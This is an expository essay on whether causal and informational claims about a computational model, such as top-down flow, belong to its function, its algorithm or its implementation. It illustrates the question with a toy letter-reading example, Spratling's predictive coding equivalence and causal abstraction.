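# Whether causal and informational claims about a computational model depend on its implementation

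## The question and the terms it needs

A computational model of perception or thought describes a process as a computation that turns an input, such as the marks on a page, into an output, such as the identity of a word. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists often add a direction to this description. They call the flow of information "bottom-up" when it runs from stages near the input to later stages, and "top-down" when it runs from later stages back to earlier ones. But the same model can take very different forms, such as an equation, a program or a network of simple units, and these may all give identical answers. It is then unclear whether "bottom-up" and "top-down" describe the model that these forms share or only one of the forms.

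A small case raises the problem. A reader sees the letters WOR and then a smudged fourth letter. Suppose that only WORK and WORD are possible, and that the context gives WORK a probability of 0.75 and WORD 0.25. Suppose also that a printed K would leave a smudge of this shape with probability 0.4, and a printed D with probability 0.6. On the smudge alone, D is the better guess. To combine the smudge with the context, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies each word's probability by the probability of the smudge under that word:

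- WORK: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30
- WORD: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

The probability that the letter is K is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.667, and the context has reversed the guess.

Here are three programs that return 0.667.

**Program A** has a word unit and a letter unit, each holding one number. The letter unit starts at 0.4, the support that the smudge alone gives to K. The word unit then passes its value of 0.75 down to the letter unit, whose value rises to 0.667. The program prints the letter unit's value.

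**Program B** has the same two units, but nothing passes from the word unit to the letter unit, which stays at 0.4. A later decision unit combines the two units' numbers and prints 0.667.

**Program C** has neither unit. Its programmer calculated the answer for every pairing of context and smudge in advance and stored the answers in a table. The program looks up the right row and prints 0.667.

The claim that top-down information changed the letter level is true of program A. It is false of program B, whose letter unit never changed, and it does not apply to program C, which has no letter level. Yet all three programs give the same answers to the same inputs. If they are all realisations of one model, it is not obvious whether the claim is true of the model.

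The example adapts one from *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981), where the visible strokes fit either K or R and feedback from the word WORK strengthens K. To compare their model with human responses, McClelland and Rumelhart had to assume that people answer from the letter level alone, not from the word level or a combination of the two. Programs A and B differ on just this point.

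The difficulty also arises outside toy arithmetic. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, describe an experiment in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. Three quite different kinds of model (Bayesian, associationist and hypothesis-testing) all reproduced the main patterns in people's behaviour, once the modellers had given each kind its own extra assumptions, such as a bias towards confirmation or a memory that decays. This match is looser than the one between programs A, B and C because it covers the main effects but not every output.

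### Function, algorithm, specification, implementation

A *function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, with no account of how anything gets from one to the other. Write c for the probability that the context gives to WORK and s for the smudge's support for K. All three programs compute the function

cs / (cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)),

which gives 0.667 when c is 0.75 and s is 0.4. Theories that stop at the function typically leave out the time and the processing steps that the answer takes, as McClelland, Mirman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition*.

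An *algorithm* is the series of steps and intermediate quantities by which something computes a function, described without reference to the hardware. Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on an exact definition, but this rough one is enough to distinguish the three programs. Program A revises the letter value and reports it, program B keeps the letter value and combines it later, and program C looks up a row.

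A *specification* states abstractly what a model computes and whatever else every correct realisation must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* follows the computer scientist Raymond Turner in treating a specification as the standard of correctness for a system, so if the two disagree, the system is at fault. A specification can contain much more than a function. The encyclopedia's example is an app that blocks calls from call centres, and its specification includes a blacklist, an update every so many days and a check at each incoming call. In the reading example, too, which programs are correct depends on how much the modeller specified. If the specification contains only the formula above, programs A, B and C are all correct. If it also requires the word level to influence the letter level before the program answers, B and C have a bug.

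An *implementation* is one particular realisation of a specification or an algorithm, as a program, a network wiring or a brain circuit.

The best-known scheme for separating these things comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels. The level of computational theory concerns what the device computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The hardware level concerns how it physically carries out those steps. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because the rules that shoppers find fair (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) define addition. It usually does so with Arabic numerals,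 starting from the least significant digit and carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, though the hardware is very different. The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio replaced their first algorithm for depth perception from two eyes when experiments on human vision gave evidence against it, but they kept their theory of what vision computes there.

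Marr used "implement" for both relations between adjacent levels in this scheme. He asked how an algorithm might implement a computational theory, and he called the lowest level "hardware implementation". His earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, which has four levels instead of three, also refers to "the algorithms that implement a computation". The usage is sound because implementation is a relation, not a kind of object. An algorithm implements a function, and a network implements an algorithm. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry describes a longer series of levels, from a client's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to the running machine, and on that account each level implements those above it.

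The question of whether top-down flow depends on the implementation has two readings, because "implementation" can mean the algorithm that computes a function or the hardware that runs the algorithm. Replacing program A with program B changes the algorithm but keeps the function, while moving program A from a laptop to a special-purpose chip changes the hardware but keeps the algorithm. Someone could consistently say that the direction of flow depends on the algorithm but not on the hardware. Mixing up levels does cause trouble in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different neural networks learn the same solution to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction.

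### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables together with a rule for each one that fixes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a definition of this kind for computational models, and it applies easily to program A. Because the letter unit takes two values in turn, it needs two variables, L₁ for the earlier value and L₂ for the later one:

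- C = 0.75 (the context's support for WORK)
- S = 0.4 (the smudge's support for K)
- W = C (the word unit)
- L₁ = S (the letter unit at first)
- L₂ = W·L₁ / (W·L₁ + (1 − W)(1 − L₁)) (the letter unit afterwards)
- R = L₂ (the answer)

Program B has the same variables but differs in two rules. Its letter unit keeps its value, so L₂ = L₁, and its answer is now computed with the long formula, with L₂ replacing L₁.

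An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. It overrides the rule for that variable and leaves all the other rules as they were, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The entry gives the example of a gas grill. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, and the meat cooks accordingly, but the gas knob does not turn. To intervene on the word unit in program A, one replaces W = C with W = 0.5 and runs the program again. The context C remains at 0.75, because effects travel only forwards, and the letter unit now ends at 0.4. An intervention need not involve human action, as *Causation and Manipulability* in the same encyclopedia points out, so a stray voltage that fixed the word unit at 0.5 would also count.

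The table gives the final value of the letter unit (L₂) and the answer (R) in both programs under several interventions.

| Intervention | A: letter unit | A: answer | B: letter unit | B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Set word unit to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Set word unit to 0.9 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.4 | 0.857 |
| Hold letter unit at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
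| Set letter unit to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.964 |

Programs A and B give the same answers in the first three rows, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell them apart by intervening on the word unit alone. The fourth row distinguishes them, because holding the letter unit at 0.4 stops the context from affecting the answer in A but leaves B's answer unchanged. Program C is not in the table because it has no variable between its inputs and its answer. One can change its context input, which changes the answer just as it does in A and B, or overwrite an entry in its lookup table. "The context influenced the answer" is therefore true of all three programs, but "the context influenced the letter level" is true only of A.

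### Influence and information

Everything in the table concerns *causal* claims, which are about what changes if one sets a variable. *Informational* claims are about what can be inferred about one quantity from another. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish knowing the state of a source from changing it. Knowing the source may help an observer predict the destination even where changing the source would not affect the destination.

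Program B is an example. Suppose it runs on many smudged words. Half of the contexts give WORK a probability of 0.75 and half give it 0.25, and these probabilities are accurate. The smudges come in two shapes, the one described above and its mirror image, which a K leaves with probability 0.6 and a D with probability 0.4. The letter unit will be at 0.4 in 45% of runs when the word unit is at 0.75, and in 55% when the word unit is at 0.25. Each unit therefore carries a little information about the other (about 0.007 bits), but setting either one does not change the other. They agree more often than chance because both depend on the word printed on the page.

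The quantity in that calculation is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is symmetric, so by itself it gives no direction. A common input can also produce it without any influence between the two variables, as *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also stresses. Researchers who want a direction often use *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the present state of a source improves a prediction of the destination's next state, beyond what the destination's past provides. Transfer entropy has a direction, but it measures what an observer could predict and not what an intervention would do.

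Lizier and Prokopenko measured both information transfer and causal influence in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, each according to its own last state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, the average transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, while a measure based on interventions gave 0.523 bits. The difference was clearest where the cells repeat a regular pattern. Transfer entropy was almost zero there because a cell's own past was enough to predict it, but the interventional measure stayed high because changing the cell's left-hand neighbour would have changed the cell. This is the reverse of Program B, which has information but no influence between its two units. "Information flows from the word level to the letter level" may therefore be a causal claim or an informational one, and evidence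 for one reading is not automatically evidence for the other.

### "Top-down" and the three views

"Top-down" here always means flow within a hierarchy of processing stages, from those further from the input to those nearer to it. A *processing stage* is a group of units that a modeller treats as one level, and the modeller chooses its boundary. McClelland and Rumelhart, for instance, have separate levels for visual features, letters and words.

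The same literature commonly uses the phrase in two other ways, one of which is to describe a research strategy. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) quotes a group of Bayesian modellers who recommend a "top-down, or 'function-first' research strategy", in which researchers start from what a system computes and only then look for the algorithm and the hardware. A researcher who works in this order may well arrive at program B, which has no top-down flow to the letter level.

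The other use is for causation from wholes to their parts. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish levels of organisation, where a whole stands above its components, from Marr's levels, which are different ways of analysing one system. In the reading example, the word unit and the letter units are separate numbers in a computer's memory, and one can affect another as any component can. The word unit is easy to mistake for a whole made of letter units because a printed word does consist of letters.

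There are three views of what fixes the direction of flow. The first is that the implementation fixes it, so a particular program, network or brain circuit has a direction, but a model stated only as a function or a set of equations does not. The second is that the algorithm fixes it, so the direction is the same in every system that implements that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues make this claim precise with a relation called causal abstraction. The third view applies only to informational claims, and holds that the direction depends on what the person describing the system chooses to label as the letter level, the word level and the information that passes between them.

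## The view that direction belongs to the implementation

On this view, direction of flow belongs to the particular program, network or brain circuit that implements a model's equations, not to the equations themselves. The best support comes from neuroscience. Spratling (2008), in *Reconciling predictive coding and biased competition models of cortical function*, showed that versions of these two theories of the visual cortex share one set of equations and differ only in how the modeller wires and groups the units. Researchers had long treated the theories as rivals because feedback between brain areas seems to have opposite effects in them.

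### Two theories of feedback

The visual cortex consists of many areas. Feedforward connections run from areas nearer the eye to later areas, and feedback connections run the other way.

Rao and Ballard's (1999) *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* presents the best-known model of *predictive coding*. In this model, feedback connections carry predictions of the activity in the lower area, and feedforward connections carry only the errors, which are what remains of that activity after subtracting the prediction. In the reading example, a word stage that strongly favored WORK would predict a K, and the letter stage would send up only the part of its activity that did not fit a K.

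In *biased competition*, the units in an area compete to represent the input. Feedback adds to the activity of the units that match a later area's predictions or what the person is attending to, and these units then suppress their neighbours. If a word stage assigned a high probability to WORK, its feedback would strengthen K and so weaken D.

The two theories appear to make opposite predictions about the units that match the feedback. According to *Adaptive learning in a compartmental model of visual cortex* (2014), these units should become more active under biased competition and less active under predictive coding. Each theory also had data in its favor. Single-cell recordings showed stronger responses under attention, while brain scans showed a weaker response in the primary visual area when the parts of a picture formed a coherent whole.

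### The shared equations

Spratling worked with the linear version of Rao and Ballard's model, in which each unit's new value is a weighted sum of other values. The model has two kinds of unit. *Prediction units* hold a stage's current estimate of what is causing its input, and *error units* hold the difference between a stage's activity and the prediction of that activity from the stage above.

The equations below follow Spratling's later survey, *A Review of Predictive Coding Algorithms*, with lighter notation. The prediction units at stage i have the values yᵢ, and y₀ is the sensory input x. Vᵢ stands for the weights with which stage i predicts the stage below it, and Wᵢ for the same weights used in the upward direction. The error units are

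eᵢ = yᵢ − Vᵢ₊₁yᵢ₊₁

and at each step the prediction units take the new value

νyᵢ + μWᵢeᵢ₋₁ − ηeᵢ.

Here ν, μ and η are constants that set the size of each term:

- νyᵢ keeps some or all of the unit's present value.
- μWᵢeᵢ₋₁ moves the unit towards a value that would better predict the stage below.
- −ηeᵢ moves the unit towards the value that the stage above predicts for it.

The stage above affects yᵢ only through the last of these terms, by way of two inhibitory connections. A larger prediction lowers the error unit's activity, so the unit inhibits yᵢ less, or excites it if the activity falls below zero. The overall effect of the higher stage on yᵢ is therefore positive.

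The next step is to replace eᵢ in the last term with its definition. The term −ηeᵢ becomes −ηyᵢ + ηVᵢ₊₁yᵢ₊₁, and the new value of the prediction units becomes

(ν − η)yᵢ + μWᵢeᵢ₋₁ + ηVᵢ₊₁yᵢ₊₁.

The resulting numbers are unchanged, but the stage above now has its own positive term, with no error unit in between.

Spratling arrived at the same form by starting from biased competition. In most biased competition models, units inhibit one another's outputs. He instead used a mechanism from Harpur and Prager in which units inhibit one another's inputs. Each unit subtracts the part of the input that it accounts for, which leaves less for the other units. An error unit performs the same calculation. He then let feedback add to the units' activity, as many earlier biased competition models did. When he set the corresponding constants equal, the two sets of equations were identical.

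### An example with one unit per stage

The smallest case has an input x and two prediction units, y₁ and y₂, with every weight equal to 1. Let x = 1, y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.8, and let ν = 1 and μ = η = 0.1. The error unit between the two stages is then e₁ = y₁ − y₂ = −0.3.

In the *indirect wiring*, which is Rao and Ballard's, y₂ reaches y₁ through e₁. In the *direct wiring*, y₂ excites y₁ without going through e₁. In one step, y₁ changes by:

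- indirect: 0.1(x − y₁) − 0.1(y₁ − y₂) = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08
- direct: 0.1(x − y₁) + 0.1y₂ − 0.1y₁ = 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.08

The direct wiring still contains e₁ because e₁ drives y₂ in both wirings. The table shows how y₁ changes over one step when an experimenter intervenes.

| Intervention | Indirect wiring | Direct wiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Set y₂ to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Silence e₁ (hold it at 0) | 0.05 | 0.08 |

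Removing the influence of y₂ has the same effect in both wirings, so it cannot distinguish them. Silencing e₁ can, because it cuts the only path from y₂ to y₁ in the indirect wiring but leaves the path intact in the direct one.

The last row holds for only one step. If the experimenter keeps e₁ silent, y₂ receives no input and stays at 0.8. In the indirect wiring, y₁ then follows x alone and settles at 1, while in the direct wiring it settles halfway between x and y₂, at 0.9. Without the intervention, y₁ settles at 1 in both. The experimenter would therefore find an effect on y₁ only in the indirect wiring if they measured it after one step, but only in the direct wiring if they waited for it to settle.

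The equivalence has limits, most of which Spratling states. It covers Rao and Ballard's linear model but not their nonlinear one. Other versions of the two theories differ mathematically, and only simulation could show how closely their behaviour agrees. The learning equations, which change the weights, match only when one constant in the predictive coding model takes a particular value. With any other value, two networks that start with identical activity could diverge as they learn.

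Such equivalences are not unusual within these limits. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (2025) derives a similar one between predictive coding and sparse coding, a theory in which a few active units at a time represent an image. The two theories are identical in a two-layer network for some choices of constants.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

The substitution explains only part of the difference between the two theories. The rest comes from how the modeller groups units into stages. From the input upwards, the units in the example are e₀ (which holds x − y₁), y₁, e₁ and y₂. Rao and Ballard put e₁ in the same stage as y₁, so the boundary between stages is above e₁, whereas in Spratling's biased competition network e₁ is in the same stage as y₂, so the boundary is below it.

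The table keeps the direct wiring throughout and moves only the boundary.

| What crosses the boundary | Boundary above e₁ | Boundary below e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards | the error e₁ | the activity y₁ |
| Downwards | y₂ inhibits e₁ and excites y₁ | y₂ excites y₁ |

The claim that "only errors travel upwards" is true if the boundary between stages is drawn above e₁ and false if it is drawn below e₁, though every connection is the same. The inhibition of e₁ by y₂ counts as feedback between stages in the first grouping and as a local process inside a stage in the second. Researchers who work on predictive coding call this inhibition the correction of a prediction error, while those who work on biased competition call it competition between units.

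For claims about flow between stages, the choice of grouping is a harder problem than the choice of wiring. The two wirings respond differently when someone silences e₁, but the two groupings are the same network with its units divided into stages differently, so no intervention on any unit could distinguish them. A modeller would need an independent reason to treat certain units as one stage. There may be none in a computer simulation, but in the brain, cortical areas could provide one, because anatomists can identify them without using any of these models.

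### What anatomy can decide

If each stage corresponds to one cortical area, as Rao and Ballard assumed, the networks require different connections between areas. The original predictive coding network needs inhibitory feedback. The network with the direct wiring and the boundary above e₁ needs both inhibitory and excitatory feedback. The biased competition network needs only excitatory feedback.

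Spratling argued that the anatomy favours the biased competition network. Pyramidal cells carry the feedback between cortical areas, and they excite the cells they contact, most of which are also pyramidal. According to his review, only 10 to 20 per cent of feedback connections end on inhibitory neurons. Inhibitory neurons in the receiving area could reverse the signal, but recordings show that feedback produces strong excitation and only weak inhibition. *What happens next and when "next" happens* (2014) makes much the same case against subtractive feedback. Its model avoids subtraction by putting predictions and sensory events, which are both excitatory, in separate phases in time.

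*Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (2009), a paper on the relay station in the thalamus between the eye and the cortex, offers a reply to this. Long-range excitatory connections could activate local inhibitory neurons, which would then carry out the subtraction. Feedback from the cortex to the thalamus does seem able to work in this way. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* (2016) describes an experiment by Olsen and colleagues, who used light to drive neurons in the deepest layer of the mouse's primary visual cortex. This inhibited much of the relay cells' response to visual input, even though the direct connections from the cortex to those cells appear to be excitatory. The cortex also excites a neighbouring part of the thalamus, which in turn inhibits the relay cells. The sign of a connection therefore does not reliably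 indicate the sign of its overall effect, although a result from the thalamus does not establish that feedback between cortical areas works in the same way.

Such an experiment cannot distinguish the two wirings in any case. In the example, raising y₂ lowers e₁ and raises y₁ whether the wiring is direct or indirect. All of Spratling's networks should therefore suppress their error units and enhance the prediction units that match the feedback. He used the same difference between units to reconcile the older data. The stronger responses of single cells under attention would come from prediction units, and the weaker scan signal for coherent pictures would come from error units or from a smaller set of active prediction units. In a companion paper, *Predictive Coding as a Model of Biased Competition in Visual Attention* (2008), he used a rearranged predictive coding model to simulate several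 effects of attention that had seemed inconsistent with predictive coding. To find out which wiring the cortex has, researchers would need to trace the connections or silence only the error units, if they could identify those units.

Evidence about what the upward connections carry can help locate the boundary between areas. If they carry errors, the pyramidal cells that send axons forward should respond as error units do. Rao and Ballard showed that error units reproduce end-stopping, the drop in a cell's response when a line extends past a certain length. Spratling reports that prediction units also reproduce end-stopping, as well as many properties of cells in the primary visual cortex that error units lack. This favours the boundary below e₁, though Spratling ran the simulations on his own model.

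The anatomical case for biased competition is reasonable but incomplete. All three of the 2008 networks need units whose activity can be negative, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Spratling later removed this problem by calculating errors with division instead of subtraction. The new version needs only excitatory connections between areas. But it is no longer mathematically equivalent to Rao and Ballard's model, so its successes are not evidence about how a brain would implement their equations.

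In *Bidirectional predictive coding*, Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025) say experimental evidence suggests that the brain processes images in both directions, combining bottom-up analysis with top-down prediction. For example, it might quickly extract important features from the bottom up, then use inference on those features to identify objects.

### Relaxation and the forward pass

In all of Spratling's networks, y₂ affects y₁ through feedback, though the sign and route of that feedback differ. Showing that the direction itself belongs to the implementation would require two systems with the same outputs, only one of which has any top-down influence. Programs A and B in the reading example were a toy case of such a pair, and the predictive coding networks of machine learning provide a real one.

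An ordinary feedforward network computes its layers in order. The input h₀ determines h₁ = f₁(h₀), then h₁ determines h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on to the output. Engineers call this a *forward pass*, and no later layer affects an earlier one. A predictive coding network built from the same layers treats each hₖ as a quantity that can change freely, and it has an error

eₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁) − hₖ

for each layer. Half the sum of the squared errors is the network's *energy*. With the input held fixed, all the other values shift little by little in whatever direction lowers the energy, until they stop. This process is called *relaxation*. Each layer between the input and the output contributes to two errors, its own and that of the next layer, so the next layer pulls on it. Relaxation therefore involves top-down influence.

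But if only the input is held fixed, relaxation ends at exactly the values of the forward pass (Gower, 2026, *POTENTIALEP*). The output layer contributes to only one error, so it stops changing only when that error is zero. The error above the next layer down then has no effect on that layer, so it too stops changing only when its own error is zero. The same is true of each layer down to the input. With every error at zero, each layer has the value that the forward pass would have given it.

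Suppose each layer in the earlier example copies the one before it, so a forward pass from x = 1 gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1 at once. Relaxation from y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.8 at a rate of 0.1 brings both values to within 0.01 of 1 after a hundred steps. In the first step y₁ rises by 0.08, of which 0.03 is due to y₂. An observer who watched the network settle would find this top-down influence, but one who saw only the final values could not tell relaxation from a forward pass.

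Predictions in these networks run from input to output, the reverse of Rao and Ballard's model. Oliviers and colleagues, who compare the two arrangements, call a network *discriminative* if each layer predicts the next one up and *generative* if each layer predicts the one below. Both kinds need connections in both directions, because errors travel the opposite way to predictions. Top-down prediction is therefore a feature of only some predictive coding models.

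In the copying example, the direction of prediction makes no difference, because the squared error between y₁ and y₂ is the same whichever of them predicts the other. In larger networks it matters a great deal. Oliviers and colleagues trained discriminative and generative networks on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The discriminative networks classified the pictures well. But when the researchers fixed a label and let the network settle on a picture, the result contained almost nothing recognisable of the class, since many different pictures fit the same label. The generative networks produced clear pictures but classified poorly. A third design, whose energy includes errors in both directions, did both tasks well. In these networks the direction belongs to the abstract model, because the formula for the energy already determines which way the predictions run, and the networks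 differ in what they can compute after training.

The agreement between relaxation and the forward pass also depends on holding only the input fixed. Training often breaks this condition by also fixing the output at the correct label. In the copying example, fixing y₂ at 0 moves y₁ to 0.5 under relaxation, but overwriting y₂ with 0 in a forward pass leaves y₁ at 1.

Gower uses this sensitivity by adding a small constant push to the output of a relaxing network, which leaves a small error in every layer. These errors give the *gradient*, which measures how the output would respond to a slight change in the input. Conventional software computes the gradient in a separate backward pass. Gower took image-generating networks that others had trained conventionally, loaded them unchanged into his relaxing version, and obtained gradients that pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those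 from the backward pass (a cosine similarity of 1 to nine decimal places). The same weights can thus serve both a one-way and a two-way network.

### One model or two

Someone could object that the direct and indirect wirings are different causal models, because the rule for y₁ depends on e₁ only in the indirect wiring. Silencing e₁ cuts the first-step rise in y₁ from 0.08 to 0.05 in the indirect wiring and does not change it in the direct one. Anyone who wants to know how the cortex works presumably wants to know what would happen if the error units fell silent, so a description that does not specify this leaves out part of what they want to know. On this account, Spratling found two models that behave alike until someone interferes with the error units, and each model has a definite pattern of flow. The objection is stronger for relaxation and the forward pass, because only relaxation has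 any flow from later layers to earlier ones.

The reply is that the shared mathematics never specified which wiring the modeller meant. In the equations, e₁ is another name for y₁ − y₂, so Spratling could replace it with its definition. An experimenter who silences a physical error unit makes that definition false, and the equations alone do not determine what happens next. A modeller who cares what happens can add the wiring to the specification. One of the two networks would then be incorrect, just as program B was when the specification required the word level to influence the letter level. Similarly, a specification that lists only a network's final outputs allows both relaxation and a forward pass.

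This reply is convincing about e₁, but it does not show that the equations have no direction. Setting y₂ to 0 has the same effect on y₁ in both wirings, because the equations determine that effect. In Spratling's case, then, the shared equations determine that there is top-down influence, while its route and the sign of its connections depend on the implementation.

It is less clear that the route belongs only to the hardware. Spratling describes his three networks as identical at the algorithmic level and different in their implementation. But if an algorithm includes the intermediate quantities a system uses to reach its result, then an update that uses e₁ to change y₁ and one that does not are different algorithms.

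## The view that direction belongs to the algorithm

If the direct and indirect wirings are different algorithms, the claims that distinguish them may belong to the algorithm rather than the hardware. On this view, causal claims about a model are more specific than claims about the function it computes, but less specific than claims about the device that runs it. The claim that the word unit raises the letter unit stays true if program A runs on different hardware, but not if program B replaces it. Applying this view requires a test of whether two systems run the same algorithm.

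### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew the distinction that most later work uses. Two procedures are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives a number n and appears to calculate

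(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

A computer prints 1 to 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. The programmer then explains that the last step is not "+ n" but "+ (2n − n)". Both versions give the same outputs, but only a machine running the programmer's version holds the value 2n at some point. Flanagan thought that both descriptions should count as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are interchangeable as ways to calculate the right number, but incompatible as hypotheses about what happens inside the machine.

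The phrase "the same basic operations" matters because it determines what counts as a step. A chip with a single built-in instruction for 2n − n might have no separate step at which it holds 2n. Pylyshyn called a system's stock of basic operations its *functional architecture*. A claim that some operation is basic needs its own evidence, as LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* points out. In Pylyshyn's test for the human mind, an operation is not part of the fixed architecture if a person's goals and beliefs can influence it.

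Buller also gives a formal definition of strong equivalence, for any system that can run both procedures. Every intermediate state in one procedure must correspond to exactly one state in the other, and whenever the system would go from one state to the next in the first procedure, it must go between the corresponding states in the second. Taken literally, this definition is too weak for questions about direction, because programs A and B satisfy it. With the word unit's value written first, they go through these states:

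| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.4 | 0.75, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.667 | 0.75, 0.4 |
| 3 | prints 0.667 | prints 0.667 |

One can pair A's states with B's row by row if each state includes the step that the program has reached. The pairing is one-to-one as long as the context leaves both words possible, because the context and A's final letter value together determine the smudge's original support, and so B's state. But the pairing matches only whole states, without regard to which unit holds which number or what would happen if someone changed one of those numbers.

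As Geiger and colleagues explain, early philosophical accounts of when a physical system implements a computation had the same weakness, because they required only that the system's states map onto the model's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is so easy to meet that claims of implementation are trivial. David Chalmers replied that the mapping should break each state into parts and preserve the causal relations among the parts.

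### What the modeller means as theory

Comparing parts requires deciding which parts of a program matter. Cooper and Guest's *Implementations are not specifications* (2014) warns that we cannot decide this from the code alone. Addyman and French had urged cognitive modellers to make their programs more accessible, with interfaces that non-specialists could use. Cooper and Guest agreed that models should be freely available but cautioned against treating a released program as a statement of the theory, because a program may embody a theory but generally contains implementation assumptions as well. Marr, whom Cooper and Peebles quote, had similarly complained that early artificial intelligence researchers treated property lists, a data structure in the programming language LISP, as a theory of how knowledge is represented.

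Program A's code doesn't show which of its features are meant as claims about readers. The program has to store its numbers to some precision, and it updates the letter unit in a single jump, but presumably nobody means either feature as a claim about readers. One modeller might include the step from the word unit to the letter unit because she believes that people's knowledge of words changes their perception of letters, while another might include it only to save a line of code. Their code would be identical, but only the first modeller's theory would include top-down influence.

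Cooper and Guest recommend specification, replication and experimentation as remedies. In this example, the modeller would first write down which features she intends as theory. A second programmer could then build the model from that description alone, and any difference in the results would point to something the description left out. The modeller could also change a feature she regards as mere convenience, for example by replacing the single jump with ten small steps, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

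### Causal abstraction

Once the modeller has stated the algorithm as a causal model, Geiger and colleagues offer a precise test of whether a system implements it. Write H for the high-level causal model of the algorithm, and N for a more detailed causal model of the system, such as a network of neurons. The test needs two mappings:

- τ (tau) translates a state of N, with a value for each of its variables, into a state of H.
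- ω (omega) translates an intervention on N into an intervention on H.

The condition is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(the state of N after i) = the state of H after ω(i).

The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed system, letting it run and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then performing it on the simple model. If the two sides always agree, H correctly predicts the effect of every intervention in the set. Together, the two mappings must reach every state of H and every intervention on H in the chosen set, but neither has to cover everything in N.

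A *constructive abstraction* is a special case in which each variable of H corresponds to its own group of variables in N. The groups do not overlap, and some variables of N may belong to no group. Each group has its own rule for turning its values into a value of the corresponding variable of H. An intervention on N must set whole groups at a time.

To apply this to program A, imagine a device that replaces the letter unit with two neurons, P and Q. P's activity is 1.2 times the letter value and Q's is 0.8 times the letter value, so their mean is the letter value. The word unit W works as before. The device follows these rules:

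- P₁ = 1.2S and Q₁ = 0.8S, where S is the smudge's support for K.
- The update takes the mean m of P₁ and Q₁ and calculates u = Wm / (Wm + (1 − W)(1 − m)). It then sets P₂ = 1.2u and Q₂ = 0.8u.
- The answer R is the mean of P₂ and Q₂.

For the usual context and smudge, the neurons start at 0.48 and 0.32 and end at 0.8 and 0.533, and the answer is 0.667. The mapping τ replaces each pair of neural values with their mean and leaves everything else unchanged. The mapping ω turns "set the neurons to p and q" into "set the letter unit to (p + q)/2".

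Now suppose an experimenter sets P₁ to 0.9 and Q₁ to 0.3.

- **Intervene, then translate.** The mean is 0.6, so u = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.818. The neurons end at 0.982 and 0.655, which translates to a letter value of 0.818, and the answer is 0.818.
- **Translate, then intervene.** The intervention becomes "set L₁ to 0.6" in program A. Then L₂ = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818, and the answer is 0.818.

The same agreement holds for every other intervention that sets both neurons, because the later rules depend on P and Q only through their mean. Program A's causal model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the device, and claims about A's direction of flow also hold for the device. For instance, setting the word unit to 0.5 lowers the final activity of both neurons.

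If only P₁ were set to 0.9, however, Q₁ would still depend on the smudge, and so would the mean. No single setting of the letter unit in program A would therefore correspond to this intervention.

Interventions also reveal differences that do not appear in recordings. Suppose a second device has the same neurons but bases its update on P alone, dividing its activity by 1.2. When nobody interferes, the two devices behave identically, and the mean of P and Q equals the letter value in both. But if an experimenter sets P₁ to 0.9 and Q₁ to 0.3 in the second device, its update starts from 0.75 and ends at 0.9. The mean would give 0.818, so it is the wrong mapping for this device. One could still keep the mean by restricting the mapping to pairs of values that occur when the device runs undisturbed, which the definition allows. A claim of implementation should therefore state which interventions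 it covers.

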